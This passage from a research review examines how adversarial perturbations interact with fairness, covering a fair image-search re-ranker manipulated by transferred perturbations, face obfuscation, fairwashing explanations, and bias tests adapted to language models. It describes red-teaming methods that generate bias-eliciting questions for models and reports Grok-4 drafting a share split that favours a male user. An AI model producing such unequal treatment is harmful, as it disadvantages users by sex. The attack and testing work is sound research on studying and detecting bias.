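These findings don't contradict the theorem, because resisting fairness-directed attacks is a different requirement from having equal error rates on unaltered data. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) provides a more direct comparison by adding a demographic parity constraint to adversarial training on Adult. The protected attribute was sex, which the models did not receive as an input. The attack could change six numerical features, such as age and hours worked, by up to 0.3 standard deviations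 each. The table shows the share of correct decisions that the attack turned into errors and the demographic parity gap under attack, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Logistic regression: attack success | Logistic regression: gap | Neural network: attack success | Neural network: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.3% | 0.24 | 18.6% | 0.24 |
| Adversarial | 2.4% | 0.19 | 3.3% | 0.19 |
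| Adversarial, with fairness constraint | 1.9% | 0.09 | 3.0% | 0.10 |

The constraint halved the gap without making the attack more successful, but it lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy rates for the two labels, by 3 to 5 percentage points. The attack's failure to improve may be partly because the constrained model classified fewer people as high earners. On unaltered data, the constraint cut the share of men whom logistic regression predicted to have a high income by 8.4 points but raised the share of women by only about 1 point. Most people in Adult have lower incomes, so moving the boundary this way may leave fewer people near it.

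Tran and colleagues also combined adversarial training with a fairness penalty on UTKFace, and found that a stronger penalty still brought the data closer to the decision boundary by their substitute measure. The two studies used different fairness measures, data and models, any of which could explain why their results differ. Rivas and Frank did not train a model with the fairness constraint alone, and they attacked each model directly. Their results therefore don't show whether adversarial training offset any increase in vulnerability from the constraint, or how well examples from an unconstrained surrogate would have worked.

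## Can inputs altered on one model make another treat groups unequally?

Inputs altered on one model can make another treat groups less equally. Ghosh, Jagielski and Wilson (2022), in *Subverting Fair Image Search with Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, built an image search engine with a fairness constraint and used altered photographs to push light-skinned men up its results. Other researchers used a similar technique to make commercial services treat men and women more equally. Transferred attacks can also unintentionally work better for some groups than others, as with photographs altered to defeat face recognition.

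### A search engine that balances its results

The search engine works in two stages. A retrieval network first scores how well each image matches the query. These scores don't account for fairness, and light-skinned men dominated the top results in the tests. A re-ranker then reorders the images to balance the groups.

The main re-ranker, Fair Maximal Marginal Relevance (FMMR), comes from the e-commerce company Shopify. It fills the list one place at a time with images meant to be relevant but demographically different from those already chosen. FMMR has no labels for skin tone or gender, so it compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that image networks produce for each picture. These networks were trained only for ordinary image classification.

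The attacker runs a website whose images the search engine will later collect. They can only alter their own images in advance, not the training data, and they don't know which retrieval network or re-ranker the search engine uses or what other images it holds. This is therefore an evasion attack without queries.

The surrogates were Deepface and FairFace, two public networks that infer race and gender from a face. Ghosh and colleagues sorted the networks' racial categories into light and dark skin, a mapping they call crude. The attack had to transfer between tasks as well as between networks, because a perturbation designed to change predictions of race and gender had to shift the embeddings of a network trained to recognise objects.

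Searching for a separate perturbation for every image would be slow, so the researchers trained a generator, a network that alters any image in a single pass. The attacker chooses a source group s and a target group t, and the generator learns to minimise two losses:

- the average of ℓ(t, x′) over images of people in group s
- the average of ℓ(y, x′) over all other images

Here x′ is the altered image, y is the person's actual group and ℓ is the surrogate's loss. The first loss makes the surrogate classify members of s as t, and the second keeps everyone else classified in their own group. No colour value could change by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. One generator made dark-skinned men look like light-skinned men to the surrogate, and another did the reverse. A third made everyone look like light-skinned men, and a fourth made light-skinned men look like members of any other group.

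### Why opposite attacks helped the same group

All four generators favoured light-skinned men, including the two with opposite aims. To see why, suppose a query returns eight light-skinned people and four dark-skinned people, and every light-skinned person has a higher relevance score than every dark-skinned person. A simple re-ranker gives each group a share of the top six places equal to its share of the 12 results, and fills those places with the group's most relevant members.

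| Attack | Groups as the re-ranker sees them | Actual top six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 light, 4 dark | 4 light, 2 dark |
| Half of the light-skinned people look dark | 4 light, 8 dark | 6 light, 0 dark |
| Half of the dark-skinned people look light | 10 light, 2 dark | 5 light, 1 dark |
| Everyone looks light | 12 light, 0 dark | 6 light, 0 dark |
| The groups swap completely | 4 light, 8 dark | 4 light, 2 dark |

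When half of the light-skinned people look dark-skinned, the re-ranker reserves four places for dark-skinned people. The light-skinned people who look dark-skinned have higher relevance scores than the people who have dark skin, so they take all four. When half of the dark-skinned people look light-skinned, the dark-skinned group seems smaller and gets only one place.

An attack that caused the model to misclassify every person's group would have no effect on fairness. It would completely swap the groups, and the re-ranker only has to distinguish them, regardless of which is which.

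The result also depends on the relevance scores. If the four dark-skinned people had the highest scores, one of the same two partial attacks would give them four of the top six places and the other would give them three, instead of two. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that their attack apparently can't be used to favour a minority group. The example suggests that it favours whichever group has the higher relevance scores, which was usually light-skinned men. In the one query where minority groups had higher scores, the attack had the least effect on how much attention each group received.

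### How strong was the attack?

The researchers used 8,692 photographs that each showed one person. Light-skinned men made up 60% of them and dark-skinned women 2.6%. The three queries, "tennis player", "person eating pizza" and "person at table", returned 330 images in total.

They measured each group's share of the top results and the attention it would receive. They assumed that 36% of attention goes to the first result, and that each later result gets 64% as much as the one before, so the second gets 23% and the third 15%. They then calculated

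η = (% change for light-skinned men) − (smallest % change for any other group)

where the changes are relative to the fair ranking without an attack. If attention to light-skinned men rises by 20% and attention to the worst-affected group falls by 10%, η is 30%.

When the attacker altered 20% of the images returned for a query (about 26 images for the tennis query), η for attention was about 30%. When the attacker altered all the returned images, η exceeded 50% for some lengths of the results list. The relevance of the results changed by at most 0.7%, so users would be unlikely to notice. The attack also harms people in unaltered photographs, because one person's rise in the ranking pushes others down. In the earlier lending example, by contrast, altering one application had no effect on the others.

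However, η probably exaggerates the effect. Because it subtracts the smallest of three changes, even random changes in the results would tend to make it positive. For example, if light-skinned men's attention stayed the same while the other groups' changed by +30%, 0% and −30%, η would be 30%. Averages for a group as small as dark-skinned women can easily vary that much. The study didn't include a control with random noise, which would show how much of η comes from such variation.

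Some results add to this concern. The attack worked about equally well with either surrogate, and its effect varied only slightly across the three embedding networks. In the study of deepfake detectors, by contrast, transfer depended heavily on what the surrogate and the target had in common. The attack that made dark-skinned men look light also did about as well as the others, even though it probably disguised few men. If dark-skinned men were as common in the tennis results as in the whole dataset, altering 20% of the images would have disguised only about two of them. The generator may have shifted the embeddings of many other images too, whether or not it changed anyone's apparent group.

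Still, the differences between queries fit the explanation based on relevance scores. The tennis results became the most unfair, and they started with the largest difference in relevance between light-skinned and dark-skinned people.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested DetConstSort, a LinkedIn re-ranker that needs a demographic label for every person. If a group makes up 30% of the results, it must fill at least three of the top ten places. When a classifier inferred the labels, this re-ranker was already unfair before the attack, and the attack made it no worse. The researchers warn that this doesn't show resistance to the attack. The evidence that the attack increases unfairness therefore comes only from the other re-ranker, tested with three queries on an engine the researchers built.

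The attack targets the information that the fairness constraint depends on, as does the poisoning attack by Jo and colleagues, who changed people's recorded group in the training data. Ghosh and colleagues recommend using self-reported demographic data, which would make a ranking harder to manipulate by altering photographs.

### Perturbations that narrow a gap

Altered inputs can also make a model fairer. In *Fairness-aware Adversarial Perturbation Towards Bias Mitigation for Deployed Deep Models*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2022) trained a generator to hide a person's gender from a model already in use. A company that can't retrain its model could pass every photograph through the generator first.

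The method treats the model as two parts. The first turns an image into internal features, and the second uses those features to make a decision, such as whether the person is smiling. A separate network, the discriminator, tries to predict gender from the features. This is similar to gradient reversal, except that the model stays fixed and the input changes. The generator minimises

L_G = −L_D − α · H + β · L_T

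where L_D is the discriminator's loss, H is the entropy (uncertainty) of its predictions and L_T is the model's loss on its actual task. The weights α and β set how much the last two terms count.

The first term rewards the generator when the discriminator misclassifies gender. On its own, it could make men's features look like women's and women's like men's. As in the search example, a complete swap would not hide gender, because anyone could recover it by reversing the discriminator's predictions. The entropy term counters this, since it is largest when the discriminator assigns both genders equal probability. The third term keeps the model accurate.

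Wang and colleagues first tested the method on ResNet-18 networks to which they had full access. One of these predicted whether annotators had labelled a celebrity "attractive". The perturbations cut its demographic parity gap from 0.502 to 0.270 and its accuracy from 82.4% to 79.7%. A network trained with a fairness constraint had nearly the same gap (0.275) and accuracy (79.6%). Perturbing that network's inputs narrowed its gap to 0.224. For smile detection, however, the constrained network's gap rose slightly, from 0.128 to 0.133.

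*A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* (2024) groups this method with others that suit black-box models, meaning models that a developer can't modify. But training this method's generator requires the model's internal features and gradients, so by the definition used elsewhere in this field, the method is white-box unless its perturbations transfer. The paper also describes a related method, FairReprogram, which adds the same "fairness trigger" to every input.

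### Transfer to two commercial services

To test transfer, Wang and colleagues trained the generator on two smile-detection networks, one with a fairness constraint and one without. They then uploaded about 20,000 photographs, before and after alteration, to face-analysis services run by Alibaba and Baidu. The table compares the results with those for the unconstrained network, to which the researchers had full access. The equalised odds difference here combines the gender differences in false positive and false negative rates.

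| Target | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, white-box | 92.6% → 92.5% | 0.175 → 0.143 | 0.077 → 0.033 |
| Alibaba | 90.2% → 89.9% | 0.177 → 0.148 | 0.095 → 0.037 |
| Baidu | 90.5% → 87.6% | 0.182 → 0.141 | 0.104 → 0.039 |

The perturbations narrowed both gaps about as much on the services as in the white-box test. Most transferred attacks do much worse. This one perhaps did well because the generator had to find changes that worked across thousands of images and on two surrogates. It may also have helped that the unconstrained surrogate had nearly the same demographic parity gap as the services, and that both surrogates were trained on photographs from the same collection as the test photographs. The remaining demographic parity gap may mostly reflect a real difference in how often the men and women in these photographs smile,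 since the equalised odds difference had become small.

The test covers only one decision, though, and the researchers did not upload images with random noise for comparison. Baidu's accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points, so part of its improvement could come from a general loss of image quality. It is also unknown whether either service used a fairness constraint. Wang and colleagues describe the black-box results as a by-product of a method designed for models they can access.

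The same approach could probably widen a gap. As long as the linear approximation holds, subtracting a perturbation that narrows the gap in mean scores should widen it by about the same amount. Wang and colleagues did not test this, but *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) cites earlier work in which malicious perturbations made facial attribute recognition less fair. The paper's own attack exploits biases that a deployed model already has, and needs no access to its training data or weights.

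### Who benefits from face obfuscation?

Some people alter their photographs before posting them online so that face-recognition systems will misidentify them. This practice, called face obfuscation, usually relies on transfer because the user can't inspect the systems that might process the photograph. For example, *Face-Off* (2020) crafts a perturbation on surrogate networks and then enlarges it slightly to help it transfer. If the alteration doesn't transfer, the person who made it loses privacy, so groups for whom transfer fails more often are less protected.

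Rosenberg, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Properties of Face Recognition and Obfuscation Systems*, compared how well two of these tools protect different groups. They used Face-Off to make one person's photograph match another's, crafting the changes on the network FaceNet. They used LowKey to stop a photograph from matching the person in it, crafting the changes on four networks together. The targets included four public networks and the commercial services Face++, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Rekognition.

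Face-Off sampled 50 people for each of four racial groups and two sexes, and paired each person with others from the same group and from different groups, giving 28,700 pairs. Matching someone of a different race or sex generally required a larger change than matching someone from the same group.

Photographs of white people had the highest success rates on FaceNet, and the researchers found similar trends on the four public networks. They report that examples made from majority-group faces transferred better than those from minority-group faces. The racial trend also appeared on the commercial services. On Azure, LowKey generally worked better for white people and worse for Black people, and slightly better for women than for men. The study presents these results mainly as curves over many matching thresholds, so it gives no single figure for how much protection each group lost.

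The group that fared worst could also change between the white-box and black-box tests, depending on the perturbation's strength. A user who tested a tool only on its own surrogate model could therefore misjudge which groups the tool protects.

Image alterations can protect groups unequally even when they don't rely on transfer. *Fairly Private* (2023) tested simple pixelation and blurring, which need no surrogate model, and found that face recognition identified white women least often under both. Some of the inequality may therefore come from the recognition systems. To isolate the effect of transfer, researchers would need to compare each group's recognition rate before and after the alteration, and compare crafted perturbations with simple blurring or noise.

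### Small perturbations and tight clusters

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the difference between groups to how FaceNet arranges faces. FaceNet placed faces from minority groups close together, so a small change was enough to make it mistake one person for another. Face-Off looks for the smallest change that works on the surrogate, so it gave these faces smaller perturbations. Smaller perturbations tend to transfer less well, which may have left minority groups with less protection on other systems.

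This could also explain an apparent contradiction in the paper. According to the introduction, people in minority groups need stronger perturbations, but according to a later section, weaker ones are enough. Both can be true if weaker perturbations work on the surrogate but the commercial services require stronger ones.

The explanation works only if the target treats the groups more alike than the surrogate does. Suppose it takes a change of length 1 to make the surrogate misidentify a minority-group face and 2 for a majority-group face, while the target takes 1.5 for both. An attack that stops as soon as it fools the surrogate then fails on the target for the first face and succeeds for the second. If the target took 0.9 and 1.8 instead, both attacks would succeed, even though one perturbation was half the size of the other.

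This explanation is also less convincing for LowKey, which moves a face as far as possible from its original embedding within a limit on how different the photograph may look. It doesn't search for the smallest successful change, yet white and Black people still got different levels of protection on Azure. Either the limit allowed larger changes to white people's photographs, or something other than the size of the perturbation was responsible. Giving every photograph a perturbation of the same length would help distinguish these possibilities.

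### Does training a fairer network help?

The researchers then trained FaceNet in two ways meant to reduce bias. The first tries to give every person the same natural and boundary errors. This addresses the problem Tran and colleagues identified, where equalising only natural errors can bring inputs closer to the decision boundary. The second uses training data with equal numbers of people from each sex or racial group.

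Neither method removed the differences in white-box tests. Equalising the errors made the required perturbations more similar across groups and roughly closed the gap between the sexes, but white people still tended to have the highest success rate. It also made the network much worse at identifying people. In the worst-served group, it correctly identified 55.2% of unaltered faces, compared with 95.4% for an ordinary FaceNet. Balancing the data reduced accuracy much less, but white people still had the highest success rate, and women now had a higher rate than men.

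Rosenberg and colleagues also crafted impersonations on these fairer networks and tested them on an ordinary FaceNet. The impersonations crafted on the network with equalised errors caused that network to misidentify between 6% and 41% of people, depending on the group, but the ordinary FaceNet misidentified at most 3%. The impersonations crafted on the networks with balanced data fooled the ordinary FaceNet at most about 5% of the time.

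The comparison lacks a second ordinary FaceNet as a surrogate, so these low rates don't establish that fairness training blocks transfer. Two networks trained separately in the same way might have shown equally little transfer, especially with an attack that looks for the smallest successful change. The test also reversed the direction Delobelle and colleagues proposed, using the fairer network as the surrogate and the ordinary network as the target.

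## Do misleading explanations and discrimination tests carry over between models?

A misleading explanation of one model's decisions often describes another model almost as accurately, but it doesn't always look as fair when measured against the second model. Tests for discrimination can also carry over, though the studies that measured this tested language models, not classifiers for loans or bail. This matters to auditors because they often can't inspect a deployed model and rely on stand-ins, as black-box attackers do.

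### Explanations that hide a gap

A company can explain a complex model by publishing a simple one, such as a short list of rules, that usually makes the same decisions. In fairwashing, the company chooses a simple model that looks fairer than the real one. If a lender does this, rejected applicants might see no evidence of discrimination and no grounds to challenge the decision.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, studied how well such imitations work. They call the people whose decisions the company has to explain the suing group. If b is the real model and e the explanation, the company looks for the e that minimises

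average of ℓ(e(x), b(x)) over the suing group, subject to gap(e) ≤ ε

This is ordinary training under a fairness constraint, with the real model's decisions in place of the true labels. The explanation's fidelity is the share of people for whom its output e(x) equals the real model's decision b(x).

An explanation can have high fidelity to a model and still hide the model's demographic parity gap. Suppose a lender's model approves 60 of 100 privileged applicants and 42 of 100 unprivileged ones. An explanation that approves the same people plus 18 more unprivileged applicants shows no gap, yet it agrees with the model on 182 of 200 decisions, a fidelity of 91%. Approving only nine more would hide half the gap, with a fidelity of 95.5%.

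Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on Adult, COMPAS, a bank's marketing records and Taiwanese credit card data. They explained neural networks, random forests, and AdaBoost and XGBoost, which also combine many simple classifiers. Logistic regression explanations with at most half the real model's gap had fidelity above 92% on Adult, 96% on the marketing data, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on the credit card data. The credit card result means little, because the real models' gaps there were already 0.04 or less. Fidelity and fairness were similar for people outside the suing group, so an auditor could not expose the manipulation just by checking the explanation on new people.

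### When the company changes its model

Companies update their models, and an explanation fitted to the old model might not suit the new one. To test this, Aïvodji and colleagues fitted each explanation to one type of model and compared it with the other three. In one test on Adult, they limited the explanation's gap in false positive rates to 0.05. The explanation had a fidelity of 95% to the neural network it imitated, 94% to AdaBoost, 95% to the random forest and 93% to XGBoost. Its gap was 0.02 or 0.03 when measured against each model, compared with 0.06 for the real models.

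Much of this transfer follows from how often the models agree. The four models agreed with one another on 95% to 96% of people in the Adult dataset. If an explanation matches the old model on 95% of people and the new model matches the old one on 96%, the explanation must match the new model on at least 91%.

The fairness constraint was less reliable. For logistic regression explanations, the table shows how many of the 12 possible transfers between different models kept the gap within 0.05.

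| Gap limited to 0.05 | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 12 | 6 |
| Equal opportunity | 8 | 12 |
| False positive rates | 12 | 5 |
| Equalised odds | 7 | 5 |

Many more transfers succeeded when the limit on the equalised odds gap was looser. With a limit of 0.03, only one transfer succeeded on Adult and none on COMPAS. With a limit of 0.1, 11 succeeded on Adult and 12 on COMPAS.

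A fairness constraint that holds on one model can fail on another because each model's decisions serve as the labels. Suppose the old model approves 50 of 100 people in each group, and the explanation approves 45 of those 50 and nobody else, so the equal opportunity gap is zero. The new model makes the same decisions except in the unprivileged group, where it rejects five people whom both the old model and the explanation approve, and approves five whom both reject. The explanation now approves only 40 of the 50 people the new model approves in that group, so the gap is 0.10. Fidelity across both groups falls from 95% to 90%.

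Demographic parity doesn't use labels, so an explanation's gap should stay the same whichever model it is supposed to describe. That fits the results on Adult but doesn't explain the six failures on COMPAS.

Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that a change in fidelity after an update is not reliable evidence of fairwashing, because many manipulated explanations lose very little fidelity. An honest explanation can also lose fidelity after an update. They suggest instead calculating the range of gaps among all explanations that reach a given fidelity. If some of those explanations have almost no gap, a fair-looking one is weak evidence that the real model is fair. The range was wider on Adult than on COMPAS, and fairwashing reduced fidelity less on Adult.

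Measuring fidelity requires the real model's decisions. An auditor who has those and knows each person's group can calculate the demographic parity gap directly, without any explanation. Fairwashing is therefore most dangerous when the company reports the fidelity itself and keeps the decisions private.

### People whose outcome depends on a protected attribute

Group fairness measures such as demographic parity compare averages, so they can miss unfair treatment that cancels out in the average. Another approach is to look for individual discriminatory instances. A person x is one for a model f if changing only x's protected attributes can produce an x′ with a different outcome, f(x) ≠ f(x′). *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts an income below $50,000 for a 23-year-old but above $50,000 if the age is changed to 33.

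Group and individual measures of fairness can give opposite results. The neural network that Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained on German Credit in *Latent Imitator* had a demographic parity gap of 0.00 between age groups, but changing only the age altered its decision for 42% of the people in the data. Age has many possible values, so a tester has many chances to find one that changes the decision.

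The definition can also miss discrimination through features correlated with the protected attribute. If a model doesn't receive the attribute as an input, changing the attribute can't affect its decision, so no case meets the definition.

### Searching near an imitated boundary

These cases tend to lie near the decision boundary, whose position a black-box tester doesn't know. Latent Imitator approximates the boundary using a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers z into a realistic record of a person.

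1. Generate a million records and ask the target to classify them.
2. Keep the records that the target classified confidently, balance the two classes, and fit a flat boundary w · z + b = 0 that separates them in the space of random numbers.
3. Move each z straight onto this boundary, and also try a point slightly to either side.
4. Turn these points back into records, change the protected attribute in each, and ask the target whether its decision changes.

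For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0, the point (2, 1) is 2 units from the boundary. Subtracting 2w moves it to (0.8, −0.6), which is on the boundary because w · z = 0 there. The two neighbouring points, 0.3 units to either side of it, are (0.98, −0.36) and (0.62, −0.84). They help because the flat boundary only roughly follows the real one.

In one-hour tests on four datasets, Xiao and colleagues found an average of about 150,000 cases of discrimination per neural network, three times as many as the best rival method. They found only about 11,000 per random forest. These totals depend on how quickly the tester can generate and check records, so they don't show that the networks were more discriminatory than the forests.

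The generated people were also more realistic, scoring above 80% on a measure of similarity to the real data, compared with about 69% for methods that use the target's gradients. Earlier methods could produce impossible people, such as a 10-year-old with a loan.

A rough imitation of the target was enough to guide the search. On Adult, the fitted boundary led to nearly seven times as many cases as a random one. On German Credit, the fitted boundary was poor at separating the network's approvals from its rejections, scoring 0.68 where guessing would score 0.5. Xiao and colleagues still found more cases there than on any other dataset, probably because so many of that network's decisions depended on age.

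Adding some of the cases to the training data reduced the share of random people whose outcome depended on the protected attribute by an average of 46%. The demographic parity gap fell by only about 10%.

### Would the same cases work on another model?

Latent Imitator uses a surrogate boundary, but the tester checks every case on the target, so it isn't a transfer attack. Xiao and colleagues generated new cases for each model, so their totals don't show how many cases would carry over from one model to another.

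Two equally discriminatory models can have few cases of discrimination in common. Suppose two lenders calculate the same score from an applicant's other features, and both add 0.1 for members of the privileged group. The first lender approves scores above 0.5, so its cases are the people who score between 0.4 and 0.5 before the bonus, because group membership decides whether they are approved. If the second lender's threshold is 0.55, its cases lie between 0.45 and 0.55, so about half of the first lender's cases carry over, and if its threshold is 0.6, none do.

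A measured transfer rate would also need a baseline, because 42% of cases taken from another model could work on the German Credit network even if they were no better than people picked at random.

Stand-in models can still help a tester decide where to look. In *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances*, Ma, Tian and colleagues (2022) trained a second model on the same data with the protected attribute changed, for instance by recording men as women and women as men. If the two models disagree about someone, the original model may be treating that person differently because of the attribute, so the tester checks that person on the original model. Starting from cases found this way, existing search methods produced an average of 3,038 discriminatory cases instead of 1,803.

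Du and Chen instead use the training data to guide the search. They estimate which other feature the protected attribute influences most, such as marital status when the attribute is age, and let both vary at the start of the search. At the end, they keep only cases that meet the original definition. This improved six existing methods in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons, covering logistic regression, random forests and two neural networks. A data-based guide can therefore help test several types of model, even if each model needs its own cases.

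### Reusing bias tests on language models

Researchers have measured transfer more directly for models that answer questions in words. In *DeepBias*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models a picture of a person and asked a question they could not answer from the picture, such as whether the person has difficulty learning new technology. The correct response was to say that they could not tell.

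They adapted questions, all about age, to a particular target model in two stages. First, they trained a question-writing model to favour questions that the target had answered yes or no. A second model then rewrote each question three times based on the target's answers. They also put the same questions to other models. The table shows how often each model correctly declined to judge, before and after the questions were adapted.

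| Model tested | Questions adapted to InternVL3-8B | Questions adapted to Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 91.4% → 46.0% | 91.3% → 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.5% → 31.1% | 89.0% → 40.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 85.8% → 29.2% | 85.9% → 49.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.5% → 50.8% | 90.4% → 49.8% |
| InternVL3-38B | 98.2% → 78.4% | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Not reported | 95.8% → 88.5% |

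The questions transferred well between small models, even from different companies, but much less well to the two larger ones. InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B each did worse on questions adapted to the other than on questions adapted to themselves, so the rewriting probably made the questions harder for small models in general. The first stage was more specific to the target, lowering the two targets' scores by 8 or 9 percentage points but changing the other models' scores by at most about 5.

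However, the test counts both "yes" and "no" answers as biased. A model that answered "no" about everyone would score zero, even though it treated all ages alike. The results therefore show that a tendency to judge without evidence carries over between models, but they don't show whether unequal treatment of groups does.

Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, used a test closer to the definition of an individual discriminatory instance. They asked a model the same question several times, changing only the user's stated sex, race or religion, and had another language model score the differences between the answers. In one example, a company founder asked for a draft email proposing how to divide the shares among three founders. Grok-4's draft gave a male user 40% and a female user an equal third.

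They developed the questions on six smaller models, repeatedly revising those that produced the most bias, and removed unsuitable ones by hand. They then tested nine leading models of 2025 on the remaining 407. Models showed no significant difference in bias between questions developed on their own family and those developed on others, and three models from families not used in development behaved much like the rest.

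The bias that carried over was mostly mild. Average scores ranged from 1.41 to 1.95, on a scale where 1 means no bias and 5 means strong bias. More than 65% of the questions about sex got a biased answer from at least one of the nine models, but that figure can make transfer look stronger than it is. If the models failed independently, each would need to fail on only about 11% of the questions to produce it.

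When Staab and colleagues replaced explicit labels with names typical of each group, their combined measure of bias fell by about 40%. A test that transfers well between models may therefore still overstate the bias that people encounter when they don't mention their sex, race or religion.
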